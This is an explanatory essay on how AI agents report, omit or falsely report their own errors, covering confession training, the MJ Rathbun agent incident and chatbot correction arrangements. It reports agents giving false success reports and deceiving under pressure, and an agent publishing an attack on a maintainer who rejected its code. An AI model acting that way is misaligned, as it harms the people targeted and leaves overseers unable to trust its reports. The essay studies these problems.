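Agents can often give a better account if someone asks the right question. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested this with 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and what risks remained:

| Who answered, and from what | Correct answers |
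|---|---|
| The agent, when asked directly | 93.6% |
| Another model with the full record of the work | 92.7% |
| Another model with everything shown on the screen | 73.6% |
| Another model with only the agent's reports | 52.0% |

In one task, an agent found that changing a password could crash some websites for a user logged in on a second device. It left this out of its reports, so a supervisor who read only those would not have known to ask about it. Adding the evidence for a missing event helped readers answer questions about it, but merely mentioning the event did not.

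Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that agents' reports on 5,851 real sessions mentioned about one action in eleven. This is not bad in itself, since a report must omit most of what happened to be readable. More worryingly, the proportion did not depend on whether a person later had to correct the work, so a short report did not indicate that the work had gone well.

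An agent also cannot report an error it has not noticed. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build software in stages and checked each stage with tests the agents could not see. After a stage failed, agents did not notice the earlier errors in 94.9% of the following stages. This need not conflict with the 93.6% in Xu and colleagues' study, because their questions covered facts already in the record. An undetected fault in the code is not in the record, so asking about the record will not reveal it.

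In other cases, agents gave false reports despite having evidence that they had failed. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent that used up its permitted searches while clearing out an email account, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. Agents in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) replaced a document they could not use with another and presented its figures as if they came from the original. Pressure can encourage this. In one *DecepEval* (2026) test, the instructions warned that an honest report of unfinished work would bring an immediate penalty, and the agent gave a deceptive report. These tests were designed to provoke deception, so they do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

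### Training systems to admit faults

Training can create similar pressure if it rewards a model for appearing to succeed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this pressure. After giving its answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a second text, the confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission in it never lowers the reward for the answer.

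In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the word counts beside its sentences to make them look right, but the first, marked "12", had only 11. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If so, the rarer the violations were, the larger the share the model failed to confess. For example, if it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of the violations.

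Most missed confessions came when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. This limits the method's value for correcting false answers. If the shop's chatbot had read an out-of-date returns page, its confession could correctly state that it had followed every instruction, and the customer would still have the wrong policy.

The essay *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* discusses why such training might work. A critic replied that if a model's confession is "this is fine", checking that claim is as hard as checking the original answer. An admission of error gives staff a place to look, but a report of no errors saves them little work unless they have other reasons to trust it.

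Another approach starts from simple factual mistakes. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. Each question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. This balance matters because a model that saw only wrong answers could learn to admit a mistake every time, as many chatbots already do when a user objects.

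False confessions remain a problem for more ambitious methods. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) added a small component to models that made them describe hidden faults that training had given them. The method detected all seven faults tested and roughly halved the rate of false reports compared with an earlier method, which had also missed some faults. An organisation that published these reports unchecked would still sometimes apologise for faults its system did not have.

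### The agent that attacked a programmer and apologised

Scott Shambaugh, the software engineer whom Ars Technica misquoted, helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. He rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and the incident made the news in February 2026. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent had searched for his personal information and presented invented details as facts.

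The agent soon published an apology admitting it had "crossed a line", according to Hoodline (2026). It had also written a second attack, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), dated the same day as the apology, which listed "Keep contributing to open source" among its next steps. The agent ran the blog but left the first attack online, so someone who followed a link to that post could miss the apology. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

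The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously about a week later and called it a "social experiment". The operator had given the agent a personality file with lines such as "Don't stand down" and usually answered its questions with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied having ordered or read the attack. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

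Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He admits that the operator's account may be invented. No outsider has the full records, so these are one well-informed person's estimates.

The operator is the best candidate to answer for both texts, having chosen the task, allowed the agent to publish without review and been able to remove the attack at any time. The developers of the underlying models had less control. The operator had switched between several companies' models, so that no one company could see everything the agent did. If the agent acted alone, the operator did not intend the attack, but setting up an agent this way and then ignoring it is careless enough to deserve blame.

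The agent's operator apologised to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize" (The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). The operator had the standing to accept blame, but the "if" leaves open whether there was any harm, and it is hard to hold an anonymous person to a promise. The agent's own apology was better worded because it admitted the wrong outright, but the agent had no standing to accept blame.

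According to its personality file, the agent would "wake up fresh" each session and its files were its memory. It could have written down a rule against attacking people and followed it. But the file also included an invitation to rewrite it, so the agent could have removed the rule just as easily. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked the website hosting its account to keep the account as a public record.

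### Three arrangements for correcting errors

An organisation could let its AI system correct errors within the conversation. It could instead have the system flag possible errors for a named person, who checks them and publishes any correction. Or it could keep the system out of the process and issue any correction itself.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Reach | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system corrects itself | Depends on noticing the error, and it may withdraw a right answer | The affected user, while the conversation is open | Weak, because no person has approved the words |
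| The system flags and a named person publishes | Better, if the person has time and records to check | Everyone affected whom the organisation can trace | Strong, if the person has the authority to offer a remedy |
| Only the organisation speaks | Good on known errors, but it hears of few | Wide in principle, but often only a public notice | Clear, though it can choose silence |

The first arrangement is faster and cheaper, but it can do more harm than good where errors are rare. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week and 100 of them are false. A checking system flags 60 of the false answers, but also 198 (2%) of the 9,900 correct ones. Customers complain about only five of the false answers.

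| Arrangement | False answers corrected | Right answers wrongly withdrawn | False answers left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system corrects itself | 60 | 198 | 40 |
| The system flags and a person checks | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| The organisation acts only on complaints | 5 | 0 | 95 |

If the system acted alone, over three times as many customers would receive a false correction as a true one. A person who always judged correctly would prevent this, but reading the 258 flags at three minutes each would take about 13 hours a week. The organisation could also do better than the last row suggests by searching its records for similar answers after each complaint.

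These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common errors are. In Yang and colleagues' sample of coding agents' reports, 37% contained an unsupported claim. At that rate, the same checking system would flag about 222 faulty reports and only 13 sound ones in every 1,000. It therefore makes more sense here to let the agent correct its own report immediately, especially as it can often run the program again to see whether it works.

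The checker can be a separate system from the one that made the error. Yang and colleagues built one that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of the agent's work. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying faulty reports and sound ones, about 13 points better than asking the same model to look for unfaithful claims. This method works because coding agents leave detailed records. To check a chatbot's answer about returns, the shop would need to give the checker the current policy, because a checker that relied on the same out-of-date page would repeat the mistake.

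Naming a person does not guarantee a careful check. An employee who had to approve thousands of flags a day would become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. The organisation should name someone senior enough to hire more checkers or switch the chatbot off. People can also give inaccurate accounts without using AI, as West Midlands Police did when it misinformed MPs about an AI error.

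The shop could combine the arrangements by borrowing the expression of concern from scientific journals. When the checker flags an answer, the chatbot would immediately tell the customer, "This answer may be wrong, and our staff are checking it." A named employee would then confirm or correct the answer and offer a refund if one was due. In the example, 198 customers a week would receive an unnecessary warning, which is a nuisance but much better than a false correction. The message would contain no apology, because nobody would yet know whether the shop had anything to apologise for.

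A shop that cared only about its own costs would still have good reason to keep a person involved in corrections. Under the tribunal's reasoning in Moffatt's case, if the shop's chatbot issued a correction that wrongly withdrew a customer's right to a refund, the shop would be responsible for that correction as well as for the original mistakes.
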